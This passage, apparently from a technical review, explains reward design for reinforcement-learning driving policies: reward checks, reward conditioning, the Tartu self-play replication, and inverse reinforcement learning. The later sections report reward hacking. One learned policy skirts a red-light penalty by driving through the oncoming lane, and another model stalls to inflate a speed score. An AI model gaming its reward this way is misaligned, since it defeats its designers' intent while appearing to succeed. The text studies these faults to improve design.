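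A whole route offers at most 100 points, so no amount of waiting at traffic lights can earn more. The formula also penalizes a crash without a large separate penalty, because the car loses the points it could have earned on the rest of the route. A crash with 80% of the route left loses up to 81 points, while one with 2% left loses at most 3, even if it is just as severe. The separate penalty has to stay small because an untrained policy crashes constantly, and a large penalty would teach it not to start driving.

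The experiment compared the two rewards on 36 CARLA routes, using the same learning algorithm for both, *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO). PPO lets the policy drive for a while, then adjusts the network so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. It bases each adjustment on a *mini-batch*, a set of recorded steps. Larger mini-batches let many simulators collect data in parallel, which makes long training practical. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the driving score over five training runs. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

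| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The additional guidance in Roach's reward helped with small mini-batches, where it scored 13 points higher, but its score collapsed with large ones. On many routes the policy learned not to drive, which earned high rewards for position and orientation and a low one only for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more data removes random variation that would otherwise push the policy out of this behavior.

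Another possible cause is that they enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of adjustments, which meant a quarter as many adjustments for the same total amount of driving. By the end of training, the policy with Roach's reward had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it might have recovered with more training. However, the policy with CaRL's reward improved with equally few adjustments.

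Jaeger and colleagues then trained a slightly modified system on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, using mini-batches of 16,384 steps, and its score rose from 31 to 64. This score was 42 points above that of Roach with its original settings, but the gap reflects thirty times as much training data as well as the new reward. A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, scored 73, but it had the unrealistic advantage of knowing which kind of hazard was coming.

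Rewards with many terms can work at scale. GIGAFLOW's reward adds up nine terms, and its mini-batches contain 256,000 steps. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8 out of 100 when the surrounding cars reacted to it, against 90.6 for CaRL. GIGAFLOW trained on about two thousand times as many steps, so the scores do not show which reward is better. They suggest that the number of terms did not cause the Roach reward to fail. A more likely cause is that Roach gives substantial rewards for being in the right position, while GIGAFLOW's continuous terms are tiny compared with the point it gives for reaching a goal.

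CaRL's reward has a single source of points, but someone still has to list the rules, choose the factor for each and decide which violations end the drive. Jaeger and colleagues set wide limits for comfort and warn that the result might not be comfortable in a real car. For nuPlan they had to add a bonus for every step survived, because the simulation always runs for 15 seconds and a car that finished its route early would otherwise lose no reward by crashing afterwards.

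### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

CaRL's results concern how well a program can learn from a reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the resulting policy can cope with drivers it did not encounter in training. It studies policies trained by *self-play*, in which a copy of the policy drives every other car in the simulation.

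They trained one policy with a simple reward and another with a complex one, each for 10¹¹ steps. The simple reward gave 1 point for reaching the goal and penalized collisions and leaving the road. The complex reward added terms for comfort, lane alignment, lane position, speed and reversing, and a small penalty for time. They tested both policies in 1,000 situations with dense interactions, taken from recordings of real traffic. The surrounding cars were controlled either by copies of a self-play policy or by the *Intelligent Driver Model*, a standard set of rules that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the gap ahead.

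With the simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions among self-play drivers. Among rule-based cars, its collision rate was at least about ten times as high and did not fall steadily during training. The complex reward produced the same pattern with an even wider gap. Evidently, neither more training nor more reward terms taught the policy to handle unfamiliar drivers. We can't conclude from this experiment that the extra terms widened the gap, because the complex reward also raised the basic collision penalty from 0.5 to 3.

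On nuPlan, the policy trained with the simple reward made slightly more progress than a leading rule-based planner, but scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, compared with the planner's 95. Nothing in the reward discouraged harsh braking or swerving. CaRL's reward, which is also called simple, includes comfort among its soft penalties. Leaving out a term for something passengers want, such as comfort, is a different decision from leaving out a hint about how to drive, though both simplify the reward.

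### Training one network for many sets of weights

GIGAFLOW addresses the problem of unfamiliar drivers by varying the reward. At the start of each episode, every simulated road user is assigned its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as input. This method is called *reward conditioning*. The same network learns to run red lights to save time when a car's weight for them is low, and to stop when it is high. Up to 150 road users share a simulated world, so each one meets a wide mix of driving styles.

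The reward weights have to be part of the network's input because they change which action is best. Two cars may approach the same amber light at the same speed, yet the best action for one is to stop and for the other to continue. Without the weights, a network would have to learn a compromise. The value network also receives them because the expected return from a state depends on them. However, each car receives only its own weights, so it must learn to drive safely without information about whether the car beside it is cautious or reckless.

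The table shows the ranges for some of the weights, and the values that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chose when they wanted safe driving.

| Penalty | Range in training | Setting for safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, before the addition for speed | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| Crossing the stop line at a red light | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Each breach of a comfort limit, per step | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 |
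| Reversing, per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 | 0.005 |

Reaching a goal always earns 1 point, so the weights determine how much other events count relative to a goal. At the safe settings, running a red light cancels the reward for reaching a goal, and bumping into another car at 2 m/s subtracts 3.2 points. For a car that has drawn a collision weight of zero, the penalty for the same collision is only 0.2 points.

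Driving style depends on discounting as well as the weights. GIGAFLOW discounts later rewards, so a long wait at a red light reduces the value of reaching the goal, and a car may get a higher return by running the light, even with a substantial penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, so that running them never benefited cars with a high weight for stopping. They report that the policy also waits at the longer lights that sometimes appear in benchmarks. The small time penalty does not apply while the car is stationary, which makes the car more likely to wait.

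To see how the weights affected driving, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and ran the policy with each in several nuPlan scenes. The preferred position within the lane made the largest difference, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. With a low weight for lane alignment, the car would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. The collision weight was not among the six most influential settings, perhaps because the car has few chances to gain anything by accepting a collision in most ordinary driving.

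In simulation with the safe settings, cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. All the other cars ran the same policy with the same settings. Familiar traffic of this kind inflated the results of Distelzweig and colleagues' policies, so the results against other traffic are more informative. In 44,097 scenes based on Waymo's recordings, the policy had 187 collisions, and its developers judged that five of them were avoidable and the policy's fault.

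Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning with this ability to cope with unfamiliar drivers. This is plausible, but GIGAFLOW also trained on 1.6 billion km of driving and made some cars brake at random or fail to see others, so it is hard to tell how much conditioning contributed. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a replication aimed at deployment in Tartu, Estonia. The replication did not match GIGAFLOW's performance, but conditioning produced the intended variety of behaviour.

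### The choice that remains at deployment

Before a conditioned policy can drive a real car, someone has to choose one set of weights for it. They can change the weights without retraining, as with the multi-objective methods described earlier, but only within the range used in training. For example, a policy trained with collision weights no higher than 3 has not learned how to drive with a weight of 30. An operator also can't add a weight for something the reward never measured, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late.

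Driving behavior is also hard to predict from the reward weights and targets. Distelzweig and colleagues trained their own conditioned policy and gave it aggressive, normal and cautious settings. The aggressive setting had a collision weight of 0.2, while the other two had a weight of 3. The cautious setting also had a higher comfort penalty and had to reach its goal at a much lower speed. Among rule-based cars, the aggressive setting led to the most collisions, as expected, but the cautious setting led to slightly more than the normal one, apparently because hesitating in dense traffic is also dangerous. Anyone choosing weights for safety would have to test the resulting driving, since raising every penalty does not guarantee fewer crashes.

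Some aspects of good driving may not correspond to any of the weights. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note that policies trained only against themselves can develop conventions that work well among copies but are incompatible with human drivers. For example, two such cars might settle who goes first through a narrow gap in a way that no person would expect. The researchers describe attempts to prevent this with elaborate rewards and randomised simulations as brittle and labour-intensive, and use a small amount of human driving data instead.

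Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest using human driving to set the weights. An engineer would adjust them until the policy drove as much like an ideal recorded driver as possible. The engineer would have to decide only whose driving to copy, instead of judging a dozen penalties separately.

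## Finding the faults in a written reward

A designer can find some faults in a reward before training anything, by imagining a drive and adding up the points it would earn. Knox and colleagues built eight checks around this idea and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly with help from the researchers who wrote them. A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a fault, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

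| Check | What to look for | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged | Hints in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | Two drives that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A crash rate that the reward allows and people would not | All 9 allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
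| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that a trained policy repeats because it earns points | One mild case |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about and the reward ignores | At least one in each of 10 rewards |
| 6. Redundant attributes | The same outcome counted twice, such as damage to the car under both collisions and repairs | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights adjusted until the trained car behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
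| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount factor, step length or conditions for ending a drive | 9 of 10 papers |

The second and third checks cover only nine rewards because in the tenth paper's task a collision appears to be impossible.

### A parked car against a crash

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often tell immediately which of two drives is better. For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives perfectly for half its route and then crashes. They presume any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

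The CARLA formula of 2017 scores a car that crashes above one that stays parked. On an assumed route of 1 km, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 km/h. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane as it crashes and 0.00002 for the damage, which Knox and colleagues measure on a scale from 0 to 1. Its total is 501, about half the 1,003 for a completed trip, and the parked car's is 0. Whatever the units of damage, the figure would have to exceed about 25 million before the crash scored below the parked car.

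Four other systems in the survey have rewards that are useful for comparison. CIRL combined imitation of recorded driving with reinforcement learning. LeTS-Drive steered a car through a crowd. The other two learned to drive round a roundabout and to cross junctions where the view may be blocked.

| Reward | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
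| CIRL (2018) | 100 for hitting a vehicle | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junctions (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | 500, plus 1,000 times the square of the speed in m/s | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The roundabout and junction rewards have the same collision penalty but opposite rankings. At the roundabout, the car earns about 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving, so it makes up for a collision in a fifth of a second. At the junction, it earns only 1 point, when it reaches the other side. CIRL's penalty is 100 points, but at 60 km/h the car earns 60 points per step, with ten steps per second, so it makes up for the penalty within a fifth of a second.

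A reward can also pass a test on a short route and fail it on a long one. The reward in the lorry example gave 1 point per metre and took away 1,000 for a collision. On a 1 km route, a crash halfway scores −500, which is less than the parked car scores. On a 3 km route, a crash halfway scores +500, which is more. Measuring progress as a share of the route removes this dependence on distance, though the penalty must still exceed the points for half a trip.

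CaRL's reward, from 2025, measures progress as a share of the route, but it still ranks a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked. The first car earns 50 points for half the route and loses 1 for the collision, so it scores 49, while the parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues designed the reward to match CARLA's driving score, which gives the same ranking because a car that never moves scores 0 there too. This may do little harm on a benchmark where every car has to set off, but an operator deciding whether to send a car out in fog needs a reward that ranks staying parked above crashing.

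### The crash rate at which driving beats parking

The junction and LeTS-Drive rewards put the parked car above the crash, but nobody sets off on a trip that is certain to end in one. The third check therefore compares staying parked with a gamble. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and let all the others end in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked have equal scores when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

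Each G is the undiscounted return of one kind of trip. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked then score equally when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), which gives p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. At any higher success rate, driving scores higher.

This *indifference point* is easier to judge as a distance:

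kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. In the example, a 1 km route gives 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per collision.

For the junction reward, p is about 0.835 and the route is 20 m long. Driving beats staying parked as long as the car covers more than 0.11 km per collision, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. For LeTS-Drive the figure is 1.02 km, the strictest of the nine. (The published calculation contains a slip. It prints the return for LeTS-Drive's crash as −515.71, which follows only if the speed is in kilometres per second. At the car's actual 1.35 m/s, the printed terms add up to about −2,342, and that value does give 1.02 km.)

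Human drivers crash far less often. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), American drivers aged 16 and 17 were in 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2014 and 2015, or one every 112,000 km. Knox and colleagues divided that distance by 37 to allow for alcohol above the legal limit, which gives about 3,000 km per crash. They write that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable under the strictest reward, but the rates they cite give a figure closer to 3,000 times.

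The comparison is rough, because police reports leave out minor bumps and LeTS-Drive's car moves at walking pace through a crowd, which is very different from average American driving. But the figures differ by a factor of thousands, which is large enough to allow for these differences.

A car trained on the junction reward need not crash every 110 m, because it scores more by crashing less. But it still gains by saving a second whenever doing so adds less than about a 1 in 220 chance of a crash. It loses 0.05 points for each second of delay and 11 points for a crash (the 10-point penalty plus the 1 point it would have earned by arriving). The collision penalty would have to be about 10 million points instead of 10 for the indifference point to match a sober teenager's record.

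### Penalties too large to learn from

With a penalty of that size, a beginner might learn to stay parked and so get no practice. This is the main objection to the third check, and it is why Jaeger and colleagues take away only 1 point. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no collision penalty at all, to stop the car from keeping too far away from other vehicles and the edge of the track. If the car crashes, it loses only the rest of the run.

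The penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on the skill of the current policy, even though the harm done by a crash does not. Knox and colleagues suggest two ways to handle this. Training can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The low initial penalty is then a temporary form of reward shaping, and it leaves the best policy unchanged once the penalty reaches its true value.

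The replies answer the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave the practical demonstration to future work. Another difficulty is that a program can learn only from crashes that occur. At a sober teenager's crash rate, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion km of simulated driving would contain about 14,000 crashes, while a training run of a million kilometres would contain about nine.

### Adjusting the reward until the car behaves

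Most designers choose their weights by trial and error. The eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had all written a weighted sum, trained a car on it, watched the result and changed the weights or terms until the driving looked satisfactory. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical sequence. The first reward gave points for every second the car kept moving. The car avoided collisions but drove too cautiously, so the researchers rewarded high speed instead, and the trained car often crashed. They also had to add a reward for driving in the right-hand lane, because the car kept switching between two equally safe lanes.

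The process produces a car that drives acceptably in the tests, but it fits the weights to the learning algorithm, length of training and traffic that the designer used. Designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and the car may then learn behaviour that did not appear in the shorter runs. Results can depend heavily on such settings, as with the Roach reward, which failed with larger mini-batches. The reward also biases comparisons between algorithms towards the one the designer used while adjusting it.

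Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if watching a car drive has taught them something about what people want. For example, a designer who sees a car brake late and frighten its passenger has learned that passenger experience belongs in the reward. Halving the collision penalty because the car refuses to move does not qualify, since the designer has learned only about the algorithm.

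Researchers have begun to automate the process. In *AED* (2025), a language model writes several reward functions for simulated road users that try to provoke accidents to expose weaknesses in a driving policy. The system trains one agent on each reward. Evaluators then use measured results and videos to choose the best and worst rewards, and the next round starts from the best. This saves labour, but the evaluators still judge rewards by the behaviour they happen to produce.

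Trial and error may also explain why the survey found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. In the mild case, a racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, where it earned the most points, instead of taking the fastest line through the bends. Reward terms for staying near the centre are still common, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists distance from the lane centre among the most frequent terms in its survey of CARLA research.

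### Loopholes in the simulator and in the score

*Reward hacking* is the usual name for behaviour that raises the reward while defeating its purpose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal 2022 definition under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies that the program is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

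Sometimes the flaw is in the simulator. The policy in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* could turn the wheels from full left to full right within a single time step, which no real steering system can do. On a physical car, this behaviour turned into slaloming. The researchers removed it by subtracting 2 points for each such reversal. The patch worked, although the fault was in the simulated steering and the points for speed had been reasonable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce the impossible movement. If it can, the simulator needs repair.

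Other scores leave something out. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, built simulated drivers whose style an engineer can adjust along four scales, including safety and speed. Each scale is a sum of penalties, and the speed scale penalises motion, so a car that barely moves gets an excellent score. An early version of the model raised its speed score by stalling. The model learned by reproducing recorded traffic rather than by trial and error, so the fault is not confined to reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues conclude that such scores are meaningful only alongside checks that the movement is physically plausible. Scores based on human ratings also have gaps. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that checks a planned path only at three and five seconds, so the path can wander in between.

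### The red lights of Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, by Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, gives the most detailed recent account of a driving reward going wrong. It describes an Estonian replication of GIGAFLOW that trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. Each episode put 32 road users in a square 200 m across for 20 to 40 seconds, and the policy's reward weights were drawn at random from the ranges below.

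| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s), with C from 0 to 1 |
| Hitting the road edge | The same formula, with its own C |
| Crossing a stop line while its light is red | 0 to −1 |
| Acceleration above 3 m/s², per step of 0.1 s | 0 to −0.01 |
| Facing against the direction of the lane, per step | Up to −0.025 |
| Distance from the preferred position in the lane, per step | Up to −0.0025 for each metre |
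| Moving along the lane at 2.5 m/s or more, per step | 0.00025 |

At the highest weights, which the team used for testing, this reward ranks a parked car above a crash. Eight waypoints are worth 2 points, and a collision at 10 m/s costs 2. Without the small bonuses, a crash after four waypoints scores −1 and a parked car scores 0. The reward still fails the third check. Its indifference point is p = 1/3, and driving scores higher than parking as long as the car goes more than about 400 m between collisions, which is the distance eight waypoints cover at 10 m/s.

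Of the team's two networks, the one that did better on most kinds of violation completed most of each route on CARLA's benchmarks but scored far below GIGAFLOW.

| Benchmark | Driving score, Tartu | Driving score, GIGAFLOW | Route completed, Tartu | Route completed, GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 29 | 93 | 84% | 97% |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 80% | 99% |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 67% | 99% |

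Red-light violations accounted for a large part of the difference. The Tartu policy ran red lights at least 70 times as often as GIGAFLOW on all three benchmarks. The team watched recordings of 110 of these violations and found two causes.

In about 84% of the red-light violations, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. In training, the car loses points only if some part of it is over the line while the light is red. The CARLA test also counts a violation if the car has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction.

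The other 16%, roughly 18 violations, were reward hacking. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane that leads into the junction. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy steered into that lane and entered the junction on red without a penalty.

Such a detour can increase the car's return, as the following example shows. Suppose that γ is 0.99 per step, that the next waypoint lies just beyond the line and that the car reaches another every five seconds. The waypoints ahead are then worth about 0.63 points. Suppose also that the red light lasts ten seconds, the longest in training, and that the detour requires driving against the direction of the lane for one second.

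| Choice | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| Cross the red line | −0.37 |
| Wait for green | 0.23 |
| Go round through the oncoming lane | 0.33 |

The penalty makes waiting score higher than crossing, as intended, but the detour scores higher than both. Without discounting, waiting would not lower the return and would be the best of the three options, so under these assumptions the loophole depends on both the short line and the discount factor. The team proposes a further penalty for driving through a junction on red from any lane.

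### A bad reward or bad learning

When a trained car misbehaves, either the reward encourages the behaviour or the policy has failed to learn what the reward encourages. To tell which, Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the total reward for the drive as it happened with the total for the same drive with only the bad behaviour corrected. If the corrected drive scores less, the reward is at fault. If it scores more, changing the reward may not help.

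By this test, the reward's treatment of stop signs is a fault. Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so Sisask and colleagues chose not to penalise a car for crossing the line at either sign. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, the car had nobody to give way to, and stopping would have gained it nothing. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

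The team also staged 63 encounters in Tartu between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who gave way in only one encounter. Copies of the same policy drove both cars, so they could work out who went first without following the priority rule, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. The reward lacks a term for giving way, and adding one is hard because the team has not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way. They suggest learning this from human driving.

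The reward has no term for courtesy to pedestrians either. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 staged cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71% and cut in front in 15%. The designer would have found this gap and the one at stop signs before training by going through a list of attributes. The gap at the end of the red line is harder to foresee, because the designer would have to think of driving on the wrong side of the road.

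Other failures look like poor learning. On the CARLA routes, the policies turned the wrong way at junctions and sometimes froze halfway round tight bends with room to continue. Both mistakes made them miss waypoints, so the reward already discouraged them. In about a third of the 56 failures examined in tests built on Waymo's recordings, the car hit the edge of the road, either by driving too close to it or by swinging its rear end into it. The penalty for this is the same as for hitting a vehicle. During training, cars whose road-edge penalty had a weight of 0.3 hit the edge no more often than cars with a weight of 1, which suggests that raising the penalty further would achieve little.

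More training, a larger network or more varied maps might correct such mistakes. The Tartu networks have about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and were not trained on any CARLA maps. But these differences do not obviously explain why they ran red lights. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, GIGAFLOW's traffic lights and its penalty for running a red one were very similar to theirs, yet its policy hardly ever ran one. They cannot explain the difference. If GIGAFLOW's stop lines also end at the middle of the road, its reward has the same loophole, which its policy's good record at red lights would not have revealed.

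## Inferring the reward from human driving

Many people drive well, but few could write down the reward function that their driving maximises. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that they could not do so themselves, and observe that people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating, which is much easier than stating a reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) takes recordings of human driving and infers a reward function that would explain them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes IRL as especially useful for driving, because recordings of competent driving are easy to find and already reflect the rules and preferences that a designer wants to encode.

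A program could also copy the drivers' actions directly, but the traffic is different every time. If a driver changed lanes to pass a slow lorry, repeating the manoeuvre is pointless when there is no lorry. The driver's preference for keeping up speed still applies. A program that has learned this preference can work out when to change lanes.

### Matching the features of human driving

The designer first chooses *features*, which are measured quantities such as speed, jerk or the distance to the car in front. The method then assumes that drivers roughly maximise a weighted sum of them:

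R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ (phi) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of unknown weights. The return, or the reward summed over a drive, equals the weights multiplied by the drive's feature totals. Two policies with the same expected totals therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove an approximate version, in which a program's return differs from the driver's by at most ε if its discounted feature totals come within ε of the driver's and the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1. The program can therefore match the driver's performance without finding the true weights.

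Their algorithm works as follows.

1. Start with any policy and measure its expected features.
2. Find the weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and measure its features.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is close to zero.

Abbeel and Ng tested it on a simulated highway. The car travelled at a constant 25 m/s, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could only choose among three lanes and the ground on either side of the road. Five of the 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nice" style, the driver tried above all to avoid collisions, and in the "nasty" style, the driver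 tried to hit as many cars as possible.

| Style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, program | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The program reproduced each style, but it matched some features less closely than others. In the nasty style, the human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the program spent 32%. The researchers chose the final policies by inspection, and there was no true reward to score them against.

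The nice driver never hit anything, but the algorithm still gave collisions a negative weight. It compares the demonstration with the policies from earlier rounds, some of which presumably crashed. The weight on collisions therefore depends on which policies the algorithm has already tried.

### A probability for every trajectory

Matching the totals leaves a good deal open, because many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settle the matter by choosing the distribution over trajectories that matches the drivers' features and is otherwise as random as possible. Any other choice would build in a preference that the features do not support. The resulting probability of a trajectory τ (tau) is

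P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

where f(τ) is the list of the trajectory's feature totals. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal scores are equally likely, and each extra point makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The model therefore expects drivers to prefer better trajectories without always choosing the best one.

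Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The logarithm of P(τ) is w · f(τ) − log Z, and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives

gradient = observed features − features that the model expects

Suppose a planner generates three candidate trajectories, each described by its progress and jerk, and the current weights are 1 for progress and −1 for jerk.

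| Candidate | Progress | Jerk | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.31 |

Weighted by the model's three probabilities, average progress is about 0.73 and average jerk is about 0.34. The human chose B, with progress of 0.8 and jerk of 0.2. The gradient is the difference, about (0.07, −0.14). Adding the whole gradient raises the weight on progress to 1.07 and increases the penalty on jerk, whose weight becomes −1.14. The probability of B rises from 41.5% to 42.4%.

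If the data contained only this one choice, the updates would never end, because scaling up both weights always makes B more likely. The updates stop when the recorded choices vary. For example, if six out of ten drivers chose B, two chose A and two chose C, weights of about 3.5 and −3.0 would reproduce those shares. The ratio between the weights gives the trade-off between progress and jerk, and their overall size reflects how consistently drivers follow it.

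### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on route choice. They tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, on a map with more than 300,000 road segments. Their 22 features described a route's road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the routes of the other 7,403, given where each began and ended.

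| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice made junction by junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Of the last two methods, one assigns probabilities to the choices at each junction, and the other, maximum entropy, assigns them to whole routes. If three routes are equally good but two share their first street, the junction-by-junction model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, while maximum entropy gives each a third. Its advantage in the table is small but statistically significant. The fitted weights are also easy to interpret because they can be converted into seconds of driving. Each additional road segment on a route, for example, counted as 1.4 seconds. But the experiment concerned which streets to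 take, which is a much simpler decision than how hard to brake.

### Too many trajectories to add up

Computing Z means summing over every possible trajectory. On a road map, Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination instead of listing every route. At each junction they add up the exponentiated scores of the routes onward from it, much as the Bellman equation passes values backwards. They also consider only reasonably good routes, which saves time.

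A car's movements have no such map. If a planner could choose among five accelerations and five steering angles every half second, there would be 25⁸ possible four-second plans, or about 150 billion. Real controls vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral that nobody can calculate exactly. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the main computational challenge of the method.

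The usual solution is to sample trajectories. *HAD-Gen* (2025), which models driving styles for simulated traffic, generates a limited number of trajectories and sums over them. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the candidates its planner already generates, and treats the driver as having chosen the one closest to the actual motion.

The sample has to include the alternatives that the driver rejected. If the planner in the example had not generated A, the gradient would be about (0.17, 0.04) instead of (0.07, −0.14). The driver's trajectory, B, is jerkier than C, the only remaining alternative, so the update would reduce the penalty on jerk even though B is fairly smooth.

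*Importance sampling* corrects a different bias, the overcounting of trajectories that the sampler draws most often, by dividing each sampled trajectory's exponentiated score by the probability of drawing it. A local approximation needs no samples. It replaces the reward near the recorded trajectory with a quadratic function, so the integral becomes the area under a bell curve, which has a known formula. This approximation ignores distant alternatives, such as overtaking instead of staying behind.

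Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is practical enough for a real car when it only has to score a limited set of candidate trajectories. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner built at the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL generates varied trajectories, removes some with a safety filter and uses a learned score to pick the best of the rest. The team trained the score on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, and the car drove itself in heavy traffic on the Strip. The paper describes this as the first use of IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic.

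### Networks in place of weights

A weighted sum can reward only what the designer chose to measure, so researchers have replaced it with neural networks that compute a reward from a much richer description of the scene. Training still raises the reward of recorded trajectories and lowers the reward of those the model predicts. But finding out what behavior a reward produces requires training a policy on it, and Zhu and Zhao explain that many early methods had to repeat this training in full after every change to the reward.

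*Generative adversarial imitation learning* avoids the repetition by training two networks against each other. One is the policy π. The other, called the *discriminator*, outputs a number D(s, a) between 0 and 1, and learns to give high numbers to the policy's actions and low ones to human actions. The objective is

min over π, max over D:  E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_human[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

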